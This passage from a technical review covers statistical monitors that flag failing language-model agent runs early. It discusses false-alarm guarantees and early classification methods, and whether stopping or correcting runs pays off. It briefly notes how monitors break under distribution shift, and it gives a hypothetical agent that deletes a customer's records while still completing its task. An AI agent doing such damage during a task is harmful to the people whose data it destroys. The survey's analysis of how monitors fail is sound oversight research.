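A monitor can also control false alarms without estimating evidence. Conformal risk control applies one threshold to the raw score at every step and sets it from complete good runs. For a false-alarm budget α and *n* good calibration runs, the rule is

(number of calibration runs with an alarm + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 good runs and a 5% false-alarm budget, the threshold can allow alarms in up to four of them. The rule also counts the next run as a possible false alarm, which makes five in 100. This rule stays within the budget on average, and a stricter version does so with high confidence.

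Schirmer and colleagues compared these two rules with both versions of E-valuator, using the same step scores and calibration data. On MATH, the strict rule caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator with its calibrated threshold, and the average-case rule caught more than the strict one. Both conformal rules raised their alarms about halfway through the solutions they caught, clearly earlier than E-valuator. The delays cover only caught solutions, so some of the difference could come from E-valuator catching errors that become visible only late.

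The conformal rules were also faster on two sets of harmful responses. They had the highest detection rate on FineHarm, where the scores came from a model trained to spot harmful text token by token, but E-valuator with the calibrated threshold had the highest rate on conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers.

The simpler method doesn't need a separate classifier for each step or a large supply of long runs, but it treats a score the same way wherever it comes in the run. If scores in good runs normally get worse towards the end, the single threshold has to be loose enough to allow for that, so it will miss equally bad scores at earlier steps, where they would be unusual.

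### Estimated ratios and changed conditions

Ville's inequality is guaranteed to hold only if the evidence is a true e-process, and evidence computed from an estimated ratio may not be one. Suppose the checker flags 30% of the steps in good runs, while the monitor still assumes 20%. The expected factor on a good run is then 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.25, so the evidence grows on average even when nothing is wrong. Over ten steps, the false-alarm rate rises from 2.6% to 10.5%, and the threshold of 20 no longer guarantees a rate of at most 5%.

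Violations also occur in real tests. E-valuator's 1/α version exceeded small false-alarm budgets on chess, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the ratios for long games. On MATH, E-valuator sometimes exceeded its budget when they used only about 50 labelled runs, but a couple of hundred were enough to prevent this. Schirmer and colleagues found that the 1/α version exceeded both its 5% and 10% budgets on Mistral's solutions.

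The formula for the evidence can also introduce hindsight. Polson and colleagues show that some measures borrowed from data compression are not valid e-processes because they divide by a quantity that depends on the total amount of data. That total is unavailable to a live monitor until the run ends.

A calibrated threshold doesn't require exact ratios, but it does require calibration runs similar to the ones being monitored, because no alarm rule can correct for a change that is missing from its calibration data. Thresholds based on complete good runs gave Dubey a 75% false-alarm rate after a change of model and exceeded their 10% budgets in Gao's AgentDojo test.

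An operator can at least watch for such changes. Li keeps a fixed set of items with human scores and regularly has the judge rescore them. A separate e-process tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. The items never change, so a growing gap must come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with a newer model, this method detected the change in all 60 runs. Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, also stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected the change 8% of the time.

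### Dependent data and the 135 forecast runs

Multiplying the checker's factors is valid because its steps are independent. Suppose instead that 20% of good runs contain something odd but harmless in the first step, and the checker flags it again at every later step. The flag rate is still 20% at each step, but all of these runs reach an evidence value of 27 by step 3, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. Because the first flag guarantees the later ones, the monitor should not count them as new evidence.

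*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) describes a severe case that does not involve language models. Han and Qu monitored systems that forecast electricity use, traffic, weather and similar quantities and correct themselves as new data arrive. The monitor compared each forecast error with the previous 250 and accumulated evidence when errors were unusually large. Its alarm threshold was 20, chosen to limit false alarms to 5%.

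The test covered every combination of three versions of the system, three forecasting models and five data streams, with three random seeds each, for 135 runs in total. None of the runs contained planted errors, but the monitor raised at least one alarm in every run. With a valid 5% limit on false alarms, at most about seven runs would have had an alarm on average.

The assumption that failed was exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the scores is equally likely. When Han and Qu gave the same monitor artificial scores that met this condition, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. Some of the 135 runs on real data may have contained genuine changes that justified an alarm. But the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data whose underlying pattern never changed, because the system's own adjustments made some orderings of the scores more likely than others.

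*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified overlapping forecasts as one cause of false alarms. The system made a new forecast at every step, each covering the next 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values. One surprising value could therefore affect 96 scores in a row. In a simulation where no change occurred, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast removed the overlap and restored the guarantee.

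Agent monitors have a similar overlap, because the prefix at step 20 contains the prefix at step 19. A verifier that rereads the prefix may respond to the same odd sentence many times. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking at how each score behaves given the earlier ones, as a correct evidence ratio does. E-valuator tries to estimate this by giving its classifier all the scores so far.

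Agent operators also have an advantage over Han and Qu, who had only a few long streams. Operators can usually collect hundreds of separate runs and set the threshold from complete runs, which accounts for dependence between steps.

### Guarantees based on final outcomes

A sequential guarantee covers only what the labels measure. In E-valuator, a run is good if it ends with a correct answer, so strong evidence against a run may mean only that the task is hard.

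Of the two Django tasks, the harder one accounts for nine of the ten failures but only one of the ten successes, so knowing the task alone gives evidence of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If the monitor also uses the checker, a single flag raises the evidence to 27 and triggers an alarm. The checker flags the first step in 20% of the good runs of that task, so at least 20% of them would have a false alarm. The 5% guarantee can still hold on average across both tasks, because good runs of the easier task start with evidence of only 0.11.

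Calibrating a monitor on outcome labels can also make it miss harm. If an agent deletes a customer's records while reaching a correct answer, the run counts as good, and an alarm just before the deletion counts as a false alarm. An operator who wants to prevent deletions has to label the calibration runs by whether the agent deleted anything, regardless of whether it completed the task.

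## Deciding how long to wait: early classification of time series

A sequential test limits how often a monitor raises a false alarm, but it doesn't balance the harm of a late alarm against the harm of a wrong one. Researchers have studied that trade-off since the early 2000s as early classification of time series. A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as those of a heartbeat or the power an appliance draws. The measurements arrive one at a time, and the system has to choose both a class for the series and when to commit to it. For an agent monitor, the series is the run and the classes are failure and success.

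### The cost of a mistake and the cost of waiting

Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, a survey and benchmark of the field, score each decision by adding two costs:

total cost = cost of misclassification + cost of the delay before committing

They then average this total over all the test series. Suppose a sensor takes ten readings from a pump, and a system has to decide whether the pump is faulty. A wrong decision costs $100. The chance of one falls as readings come in, but each reading also costs something, because a faulty pump goes on doing damage. The last three columns give the expected total for three different costs per reading:

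| Readings seen | Chance of a mistake | $1 per reading | $5 per reading | $10 per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | $32 | $40 | **$50** |
| 4 | 15% | $19 | **$35** | $55 |
| 6 | 8% | $14 | $38 | $68 |
| 8 | 5% | **$13** | $45 | $85 |
| 10 | 4% | $14 | $54 | $104 |

Averaged over all pumps, the best time to commit is after eight readings at $1 per reading, after four at $5, and after two at $10. A good system commits sooner when a pump's readings are clear and waits longer when they are ambiguous. The best time for a particular pump can be found only in hindsight, from the complete series, so a live system can only estimate it.

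### How a system decides to commit

Most systems have two parts. A classifier estimates the chance of each class from the readings so far, and a trigger determines when to accept the classifier's answer.

The simplest trigger commits to a classification as soon as the most likely class reaches a fixed probability, such as 90%. It uses only the current estimate, so one odd reading can set it off.

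A trigger can instead require agreement over several steps, as in *TEASER* (Schäfer, 2019). TEASER usually checks a series at 20 evenly spaced points. At each point the classifier picks a class, and a second model, trained only on the classifier's correct answers, judges whether the new answer resembles them. In one example, the classifier often mistakes other appliances for microwaves, so the second model accepts "microwave" only at a probability of 95% but accepts "digital receiver" at 60%. TEASER commits once the same class has passed this check a set number of times in a row, between one and five. On 45 datasets, it was right 75% of the time after seeing 23% of the series on average, while four older methods waited for between 49% and 71%.

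Other triggers estimate whether waiting would lower the expected cost. CALIMERA, a 2023 method that Renault and colleagues include in their benchmark, predicts the difference between the cost of committing now and the lowest cost it could expect later. Suppose that, in the pump example, waiting costs $5 per reading. After two readings, committing has an expected cost of $30, excluding the cost of earlier delay. Waiting for two more would cost $10 and lower the expected cost of a mistake to $15, for a total of $25, so the system waits. After four readings, committing costs $15 and waiting for two more costs $10 + $8 = $18, so it commits. CALIMERA learns to make these predictions from complete training series, but the live system reads only the prefix.

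### Accuracy and earliness in one number

Many papers do not state any costs. They report accuracy together with earliness, which is the average share of the full series that the system saw before committing, so lower is better. Schäfer combines the two in a harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = 2 × accuracy × (1 − earliness) / (accuracy + 1 − earliness)

This score is high only if the system is both accurate and early, but it also sets a trade-off between the two that the operator didn't choose. On PLAID, a set of power readings from household appliances, TEASER was right 91.6% of the time after seeing 64% of the series. ECDIRE, an older method, was right 63% of the time after seeing 21%. The harmonic mean favours ECDIRE by 0.70 to 0.52. But suppose the harm from waiting grows evenly over the series. The total harm from mistakes and waiting is then lower with TEASER, despite its lower score, whenever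 waiting for the whole series is less than about two thirds as harmful as a mistake.

Earliness also depends on the full length of the series. In the usual test sets, every series has the same length, which is known beforehand, so a live system can use it. The length of an agent's run is unknown until the run ends, so a live monitor can't tell when it has reached a checkpoint set as a share of the run.

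### The case that early classification does not work

Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) argued in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* that it was unclear whether any published method could work in practice. They blamed the definition of the problem more than the algorithms. Researchers had tested nearly all the methods on the UCR archive, a public collection of series already extracted from the surrounding data. Within each dataset, the series are the same length and roughly aligned, and each belongs to one of the classes. A live sensor, by contrast, produces an unbroken stream, most of which belongs to no class of interest.

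Such a stream contains many patterns that resemble a target. A system that listens for the spoken words "cat" and "dog" would respond to the start of "cattle" and "dogmatic". Part of a target can also occur alone, as "light" does when the target is "lightweight". Unrelated events can have the same shape, just as "flour" sounds like "flower". An early answer is meant to let someone act at once, so withdrawing it when the rest of the word arrives does not solve the problem.

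Wu and colleagues searched for look-alikes of this last kind using GunPoint, a popular dataset in the field that records the right-hand movements of actors as they either draw and aim a gun or point a finger. They picked two gestures at random and looked for similar shapes in an hour of eye movements, eight hours of insect behaviour and an artificial random walk of about 17 million points. All three contained stretches that resembled one of the gestures more closely than the other gesture did.

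They then placed GunPoint gestures between long stretches of random walk and ran TEASER on the result. It raised thousands of false alarms for every correct one. To show how many an operator could tolerate, they imagined a chemical plant where an incident costs $1,000 to clean up and acting on a warning costs $200. They put the break-even point at five false alarms per correct one, but it is four, because acting on the correct warning also costs $200, leaving $800 to cover the false ones.

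Another objection concerns normalisation, a standard preparation step that subtracts a series' average from every value and divides the result by the series' standard deviation. Datasets in the archive usually come normalised over the whole series, so the early values depend on later ones. Suppose two series both begin 4, 4, and one continues 8, 8 while the other continues 0, 0. After normalisation, the first becomes −1, −1, 1, 1 and the second becomes 1, 1, −1, −1. A classifier could now tell from the first value whether the series will rise or fall, although a live system would have seen the same 4 in both cases.

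Wu and colleagues tested how much the older methods relied on normalised values by shifting each GunPoint test series up or down by a small random amount, roughly the effect of tilting the camera by two degrees. An ordinary classifier can undo the shift by normalising the finished series again, but an early classifier can't, because it has to decide before the series is complete.

| Method | Accuracy on normalised series | Accuracy on shifted series | Drop in percentage points |
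|---|---|---|---|
| ECTS, and a relaxed version of it | 86.7% | 68.7% | 18.0 |
| EDSC-CHE | 94.7% | 62.7% | 32.0 |
| EDSC-KDE | 95.3% | 58.7% | 36.6 |
| Reliability classifier | 90.0% | 70.0% | 20.0 |
| Reliability classifier, LDG version | 91.3% | 71.3% | 20.0 |

GunPoint has two classes, so guessing would get about half the series right, and the method that was most accurate on the original data ended up closest to that accuracy. TEASER avoids this fault by normalising each prefix with only the values seen so far. It still failed on the random walks, so correcting the normalisation does not solve the problem of look-alikes.

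Some of the reported earliness may also come from how the data were recorded. Keogh, who created GunPoint in 2003, had the actors follow a metronome that beeped every five seconds. They made the gesture in about two seconds and then rested their hand until the next beep, so the last one or two seconds of most series contain nothing useful. Padding like this improves the earliness score even though the system decides no sooner. If a system commits at reading 30 of 60, its earliness is 50%. Adding 90 readings of a resting hand to the end of every series lowers the earliness of the same decision to 20%. With an accuracy of 90%, the harmonic mean of accuracy and one minus earliness rises from 0.64 to 0.85.

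Even a real gain in time can be useless. One paper proposed classifying abnormal heartbeats after 64% of the beat. A beat lasts about half a second, so the doctor would get the alert 0.18 seconds sooner, with a 17% chance that it was false. Wu and colleagues asked anyone proposing a method to consider the consequences of false alarms and misses, how common the target is, how often look-alikes occur, and whether the normalisation can be done live. They also asked for public datasets from real problems where an early answer would be useful, and said they knew of none.

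### The reply

Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, answered that people and animals constantly have to act on incomplete information. An animal that waits until it is certain it sees a leopard is likely to be killed, while one that runs from every rustle wastes energy. Early classification is the study of this compromise between waiting and acting, and a few invented sentences do not prove that the compromise is impossible in most applications.

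Their main technical argument is that a trained system can learn which beginnings are ambiguous. If "cat" often turns into "cattle" or "catalog" in the training data, the system will learn that the first syllable predicts little, and it will wait. They don't see the heartbeat example as a problem either, because a delay of a fraction of a second does almost no harm there, so a system that minimises the combined harm from errors and delay should wait for the whole beat. In other settings the delay matters, and half an hour may be critical for a grid operator who has to start a thermal power plant before a peak in demand.

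On this view the padding in GunPoint is also irrelevant, because the goal is to lower the combined penalty for mistakes and delay, not the share of the series that a system needs. Achenchabe and colleagues concede that normalisation leaks information about the future and casts doubt on some published scores. They reply that many methods don't need it because they don't compare shapes by distance, and they recommend dropping normalised datasets from the benchmarks. As for the lack of applications, they say companies keep some confidential and are still developing others.

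The argument about ambiguity is right, but it depends on what the training data contain. A system trained only on "cat" and "dog" cannot learn about "cattle", and the archive's datasets are limited in the same way. Achenchabe and colleagues also say that the field assigns labels to entire series with a beginning and an end, and they list data streams as an open problem, but this does not address the experiment with the random walks.

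Agent runs are easier to classify early than an endless stream, because each run has a definite start and the operator can label every finished one. Wu and colleagues accept a similar case, in which a player presses a button on a game controller to mark the start of a gesture. Different runs can still begin alike, as the two sales runs do until the note about currencies. But an operator who trains and tests a monitor on ordinary traffic will have many good runs that begin like bad ones, and the monitor can learn to wait in those cases.

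### What the later benchmark found

Three of the four people who wrote the reply also worked on the survey by Renault and colleagues, which addressed several of the complaints. It reports that 71% of the archive datasets used in this field are normalised over the whole series. Because dropping them would remove most of the evidence, the survey adds a second collection of 34 datasets that are not normalised this way. It also pairs every trigger with the same classifier, compares them all by average total cost, and includes two naive rules, committing at the first opportunity and waiting for the whole series.

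Renault and colleagues compared nine triggers on 77 archive datasets, with a delay cost that rose evenly over time, and repeated the test with different weights on mistakes and delay. With equal weights, four triggers did significantly better than the rest, including CALIMERA and the fixed probability threshold. The threshold rule is so simple that Renault and colleagues believe nobody had published it as a method in its own right. The two naive rules beat most of the published methods at seven of the ten weightings. TEASER in its original form, tuned for the harmonic mean, made the same decisions regardless of the costs.

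The ranking changed when a missed anomaly cost 100 times as much as a false alarm and the delay cost grew exponentially. On the new datasets, the best trigger was ECONOMY, which estimates future costs from how similar training series continued. The fixed threshold was no longer in the top group but still did well, partly because the delay cost stayed low until about 60% of the series had passed, and the threshold had usually triggered by then. On the older archive datasets with the same costs, CALIMERA was clearly best. Evaluations of a new trigger should therefore use the operator's own costs and include a tuned threshold in the comparison.

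The benchmark compares triggers fairly, but it provides little evidence about how often early classification is worth attempting. Renault and colleagues chose the new datasets because classification on them improves as more of the series arrives. Every test series still has a start, an end and a class.

### How much the leak from the future is worth

Renault and colleagues also measured the effect of normalisation by running all nine triggers on raw and normalised copies of 35 datasets. If the leak inflated scores, the triggers should have scored better on the normalised copies. Only ECDIRE did. Two others scored significantly worse on normalised data, and the differences for the remaining six could have been chance. The three significant differences appeared only when mistakes had 80% of the weight.

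This is compatible with the results on GunPoint, because the two tests measure different things. Wu and colleagues trained on normalised series and tested on shifted ones, which shows what happens when a system first receives raw data. Renault and colleagues used the same kind of data for training and testing, which shows whether normalisation inflates a benchmark score. Their classifier, MiniROCKET, is also largely insensitive to shifts, because its filters' weights add up to zero. The older methods on GunPoint mostly compared raw distances, which a shift changes directly.

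Hossain and Gani (2026) also found a small leak in a test on satellite data. In *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, they predicted the fate of 1,000 meltwater lakes in Greenland. The usual preparation of such data fills gaps from the observations on both sides, smooths each day with the days after it, and rescales by whole-season statistics. Hossain and Gani replaced each step with one that uses only past days. The conventional version was at most 1.3 percentage points better at any of 14 cutoff dates.

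Neither result shows that a leak will be harmless elsewhere. An evaluator can check whether a leak affects the scores by preparing the data again with past values only and comparing the results. The same mistake is easy to make with agents, for instance by dividing each step's length by the average for the run, which includes steps that have not happened yet.

Hossain and Gani's main finding is that some outcomes can be classified earlier than others. They retrained a classifier at each cutoff and recorded when each outcome first reached an F1 of 80%. Lakes that drained rapidly reached it by 15 July and slowly draining ones by 1 August. Lakes that snow would bury took until 1 September, and lakes that would refreeze until 15 September, since the evidence for both is largely that no drainage has happened. TEASER, run on the same lakes, committed to a prediction at a median date of 15 May for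 all four outcomes and was right about 60% of the time. A single trigger can therefore commit too early on outcomes whose evidence comes late. An agent monitor has the same difficulty if it must catch both a wrong command, which is visible at once, and a forgotten step, which may not be visible until the agent stops.

### Where the evidence lies in dialogs and agent runs

*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied early classification to conversations and language-model agents, using five collections. PCS contains a company's customer-support chats, which count as failures if the problem is not resolved. BETOLD contains appointment-booking conversations, and in P4G one person tries to persuade another to give to charity. In AppWorld, agents operate everyday apps through code, and in ALFWorld they do household tasks in a text game.

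To see where signs of failure appear, they had three language models read 100 complete failed runs from each collection and rate every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. The last two columns describe turns with an average rating of at least 4.

| Collection | Runs | Share that fail | Median turns | Highly relevant turns | Average position of the first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
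| PCS | 24,128 | 49.8% | 53 | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
| BETOLD | 13,524 | 33.3% | 23 | 5.4% | 84% |
| P4G | 1,017 | 46.4% | 21 | 9.0% | 59% |
| AppWorld | 4,725 | 59.8% | 26 | 11.3% | 63% |
| ALFWorld | 11,481 | 32.6% | 44 | 9.5% | 69% |

Relevant turns are therefore few and mostly late. A human annotator who rated 50 of the runs found a similar pattern, and the human and model ratings had correlations of 0.49 to 0.74. But the raters had all seen how the run ended, so hindsight may have influenced them. Baidya and colleagues treat the ratings as descriptive and do not train on them.

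### Learning which turns matter from outcomes alone

The basic predictor learns from conversation prefixes, each labelled with the outcome of the whole conversation. A small language model turns the latest part of the conversation into 1,024 numbers, and a simple network uses them to estimate the chance of failure. This method treats every prefix alike, although most contain little evidence about the outcome.

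Baidya and colleagues add a model that learns how much each turn contributes, using an approach called multiple-instance learning. It treats a finished run as a bag of turns with a single label. One network gives each turn a risk between 0 and 1, and another gives it a weight. The prediction for the run is the weighted average:

run risk = sum over turns of (the turn's share of the total weight) × (the turn's risk)

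Training adjusts both networks until the runs' estimated risks fit the known outcomes. The weight tends to shift to the turns that best separate failing runs from successful ones. This requires no labels for individual turns.

This model cannot run live, because a turn's share of the weight depends on later turns. If the first two turns have a weight of 1 each, each has a share of 50%. A third turn with a weight of 8 would cut both shares to 10%. Baidya and colleagues therefore use finished runs to train another network to predict, from the prefix alone, the share each turn will have at the end. The live monitor multiplies that predicted share by the turn's risk, keeps the ten largest results so far, and combines them with the basic predictor's estimate.

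The combined estimate then goes to a trigger. The simplest trigger raises an alarm when the estimate crosses a fixed threshold. A more elaborate one, α-STOP, is trained on recorded runs, with one penalty for each turn it waits and another for a wrong verdict. Never raising an alarm counts as predicting success. The operator sets the relative size of the two penalties by choosing α, and can change it later without retraining. The penalty for waiting uses a fixed typical length for each collection of runs instead of the run's own length.

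Baidya and colleagues compared methods by hypervolume. Each setting of a monitor gives one combination of accuracy and earliness, and hypervolume is the area of all combinations that at least one setting equals or beats, so higher is better. The last column is for a large language model that reads each prefix and outputs an estimated chance of failure. The researchers tried GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and used whichever did best on validation data.

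| Collection | Basic predictor, threshold | Combined predictor, threshold | Combined predictor, α-STOP | Large language model, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.644 | 0.694 | 0.734 | 0.710 |
| BETOLD | 0.464 | 0.511 | 0.584 | 0.505 |
| P4G | 0.654 | 0.675 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| AppWorld | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.744 | 0.719 |
| ALFWorld | 0.879 | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.846 |

When the threshold followed the same simple rule, evidence from individual turns clearly helped on PCS and BETOLD. On the two agent collections, the gain was 0.01 or less, and the 90% intervals overlap. On PCS, turn evidence alone was more accurate than the combined predictor (89.0% against 81.3%), but its alarms came so late that its hypervolume was only 0.574.

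The best-supported result is that the small monitor is faster and cheaper than GPT-5.2. Per decision, it took about a tenth of a second or less and cost at most $0.000025, while GPT-5.2 took about three to four seconds and cost one to three cents. An operator could afford to use the small monitor after every turn of every run.

The comparison between triggers is less certain. Baidya and colleagues kept the best 11 settings of each method, chosen for the highest hypervolume, but they tried 100 settings of α-STOP and only 11 for each of two other methods. The accuracies also come from the best setting in each sweep, so they are biased upward, as they would be if a threshold were picked on the test runs. P4G has only 102 test dialogs, and the 90% interval for α-STOP's accuracy on it is 71% to 84%.

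Hypervolume also rewards alarms that an operator would not want. If the reference point is zero accuracy at the end of a run, a monitor that flagged every AppWorld run at the first turn would score about 0.57, because about 60% of those runs fail. Earliness is averaged over all runs with an alarm, so an early false alarm improves it as much as an early correct one. Recall at a fixed false-alarm budget would be more informative to an operator.

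Differences between agents may also explain part of the agent results. The AppWorld runs come from seven models, ranging from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5, and the ALFWorld runs come from three. A monitor could score well by recognising a weak model's style or a hard task before anything has gone wrong. Each model attempted each test task only once, so nobody can calculate a within-task AUROC from these runs.

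## Measuring whether acting on the alarm helps

An alarm can be correct and early and still do no good. If a user asks an agent to update a file that no longer exists, a monitor may predict the failure at step 2, but neither a warning nor a restart will bring the file back. Acting on alarms also interrupts some runs that would have succeeded. *Learn then Bet* (2026), a method for setting alarm rules, gives guarantees about false alarms and detection, but notes that the effect of the resulting action depends on the application. To find out whether a monitor is useful, an evaluator has to test it together with a response, and state three things beforehand:

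- The response, such as stopping the run, restarting it, undoing the last action, warning the agent or handing the task to a person.
- The cost of the response and of the monitoring, in the same unit as the benefit.
- What would have happened without the response, including whether someone would have retried a failed task anyway.

The last of these is the hardest to establish, because a log records only what happened after the choice that was made.

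### Trying several responses from the same moment

In a simulation, an evaluator can go back to the moment of the alarm and try something else. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did this with robot arms controlled by AI models. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the robot normally and save the complete state of the simulation every 8 or 10 steps.
2. Restore a saved state and continue from it several times, with small random changes to the arm's movements. Do this for each response.
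3. Estimate each response's chance of success from that point, erring on the low side because there are only 4 to 16 continuations.
4. Find the last saved point from which at least one response succeeds half the time or more.

One experiment compared letting the robot continue against making it perform a fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the arm freezes, lets go of anything it holds, pulls back and then continues. One robot model failed 66 runs in the main test. Only 14 of these had any point from which simply continuing would work at least half the time, and the last such point typically came at step 44 of 220. With the manoeuvre, the number of recoverable runs rose to 33, so whether a run can be saved depends on the response. But in a test with a deliberately weakened robot, the manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

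An alarm after the last recoverable point is too late to save the attempt, but a high share of late alarms doesn't prove that a monitor is slow. In the tests of that robot model, alarms raised at random times also came too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged 15 combinations of monitor and test setting on five conventional criteria, covering AUROC and timing. A monitor passed a criterion if its 95% interval was entirely better than a reference value. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 verdicts, which overlap and so are not independent tests. They passed in 0 of 15 when the test was whether stopping and restarting at the alarm cost less per completed task than never intervening. No combination was therefore shown to lower costs, although some may have made little difference.

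The length of the runs helps explain the good conventional scores. Every failed run lasted until the 220-step limit, so counting steps alone gave an AUROC of 1.000. One monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the calculation used only the early part of each run.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

The 1,000-run example, in which 100 runs fail, illustrates the cost comparison. Suppose a restart costs 1, each step costs 0.1, and the operator restarts every failed task until it succeeds. Without a monitor, 1,000 runs of ten steps cost 1,000 and the 100 restarts cost 100. These runs complete 900 tasks, so the cost per completed task is 1,100 / 900 = 1.22.

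Now suppose the monitor flags 90 of the 100 failing runs and the average alarm comes at step 6. Each correct alarm saves four steps, worth 0.4. It doesn't save the restart, which the failed task would have needed anyway. The total saving is 90 × 0.4 = 36.

A false alarm also saves four steps, but it adds a restart and throws away a run that was about to finish. The operator has to complete that task again, at an average cost of 1.22. Each false alarm therefore costs 1 − 0.4 + 1.22 = 1.82, and the saving of 36 pays for about 20 of them, or 2.2% of the 900 good runs. As a formula, with *s* for the value of the steps saved by an alarm:

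break-even rate = (failing runs / good runs) × (share of failures flagged × s) / (restart cost − s + cost per completed task)

= 0.111 × 0.36 / (0.6 + 1.22) = 2.2%

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate is 5%. Its 45 false alarms cost 82, more than twice what its correct alarms save, so the cost per completed task rises from 1.22 to 1.28. If the alarms came at step 2 instead of step 6, the break-even rate would be 5.6%, and the same monitor would save slightly more than it costs.

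In the main robot test, 13.7% of runs failed, and a typical successful run used a tenth of the resources of a restart. One monitor, which counted how long the arm had stayed nearly still, flagged 88% of the failures, at step 133 on average. Its break-even false-alarm rate was 1.0%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had set the threshold for a 5% rate, and the actual rate on new runs was 7.25%. Even a perfect detector that flagged every failure at the first step would have broken even at a rate of only about 3%.

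Restarts are expensive in this test, but using the monitor still lost money when a successful run cost half as much as a restart. Replacing the restart with the recovery manoeuvre reduced the losses by a factor of 3 to 13 but did not establish a gain. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test runs. Monitoring produced a gain in some tests of weakened robots, and the gain was largest where 34% of runs failed.

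The formula assumes that every replacement run has the average chance of success, which is too high for hard tasks. On the harder Django task, where 90% of attempts fail, the cost per completed task with the example's prices is (1 + 0.9) / 0.1 = 19. A false alarm on this task would cost 19.6 instead of 1.82. A monitor that mainly recognises hard tasks will raise its false alarms on those tasks, where successes are hardest to replace.

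### Stopping coding runs to save tokens

Restarting a coding agent may require almost no resources, so the main question is whether the tokens saved by stopping one run can be used to solve more tasks elsewhere. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying the Laguna runs, which include ten attempts at each task. A policy picks a task, and the replay draws one of that task's recorded attempts at random and subtracts its tokens from a budget. If a monitor stops the attempt, the replay subtracts only the tokens used so far. The score is the number of different tasks solved, out of 250, before the budget runs out.

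Stopping runs based on the Automata predictor's score after five turns did no better than attempting the tasks in rotation and letting every run finish. A policy that chose tasks by their estimated difficulty and cost, and never stopped a run, solved 17 to 49 more tasks than the stopping policy. Adding the monitor to this second policy reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

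The researchers then tried artificial monitors whose within-task AUROC they could set. Stopping runs helped only when the AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had measured had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, but it did at 25 million. This is probably because a good policy uses a small budget on easy tasks, where few runs fail, so stopping them early saves few tokens.

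These thresholds apply to particular benchmarks and budgets. The better policy also used each task's average token cost from the recorded runs, which an operator would not know for a new task.

Stopping runs early can save money if the monitor is cheap and rarely stops a run that would have succeeded. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to check a coding run every three steps, starting at step 5. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, the total cost of the agent and monitor per solved task fell by 4.5% for one agent. The monitor kept 99% of the successful runs but stopped only 5% of the failing ones.

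On a more expensive set of tasks, the same agent's cost per solved task fell by 24%, but the monitor stopped 40 of 144 successful runs. Cost per solved task treats all tasks as interchangeable, which suits an operator whose budget can't cover every task. An operator who needs those 40 tasks done would have to pay to run them again. Saving tokens with E-valuator also meant losing some correct answers.

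Liang and colleagues also tested large language models as monitors. Claude Opus 5 ranked failing runs better than any other monitor in the study, but it raised the cost per solved task by 35% because running it cost $127, more than it saved.

### Interventions that disrupt good runs

Stopping a good run wastes it, and trying to correct one can turn it into a failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict failure during a run. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94, but that figure pools steps from 21 tasks, so differences in task difficulty may account for part of it.

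When the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's input. Each response was tested with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones, giving four versions. The table shows the share of tasks solved on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and on ALFWorld, the text game with household tasks.

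| Agent's model | Benchmark | No intervention | With intervention, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | HotpotQA | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | HotpotQA | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | HotpotQA | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | ALFWorld | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | ALFWorld | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | ALFWorld | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

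Nearly all the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. An agent that had to undo a correct answer often abandoned it and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions. In one test with Qwen, the success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but came at random steps. The critic's timing therefore avoided little of the damage caused by interrupting the agent.

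Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with a simple formula:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The failure rate without intervention is *p*. The recovery rate *r* is the share of failed tasks that succeed with intervention, and the disruption rate *d* is the share of successful tasks that fail with it. Intervention helps only if *p* is greater than d / (r + d).

They recommend estimating the three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the failure rate had to exceed 82% for acting on the alarm to help. It was 89%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

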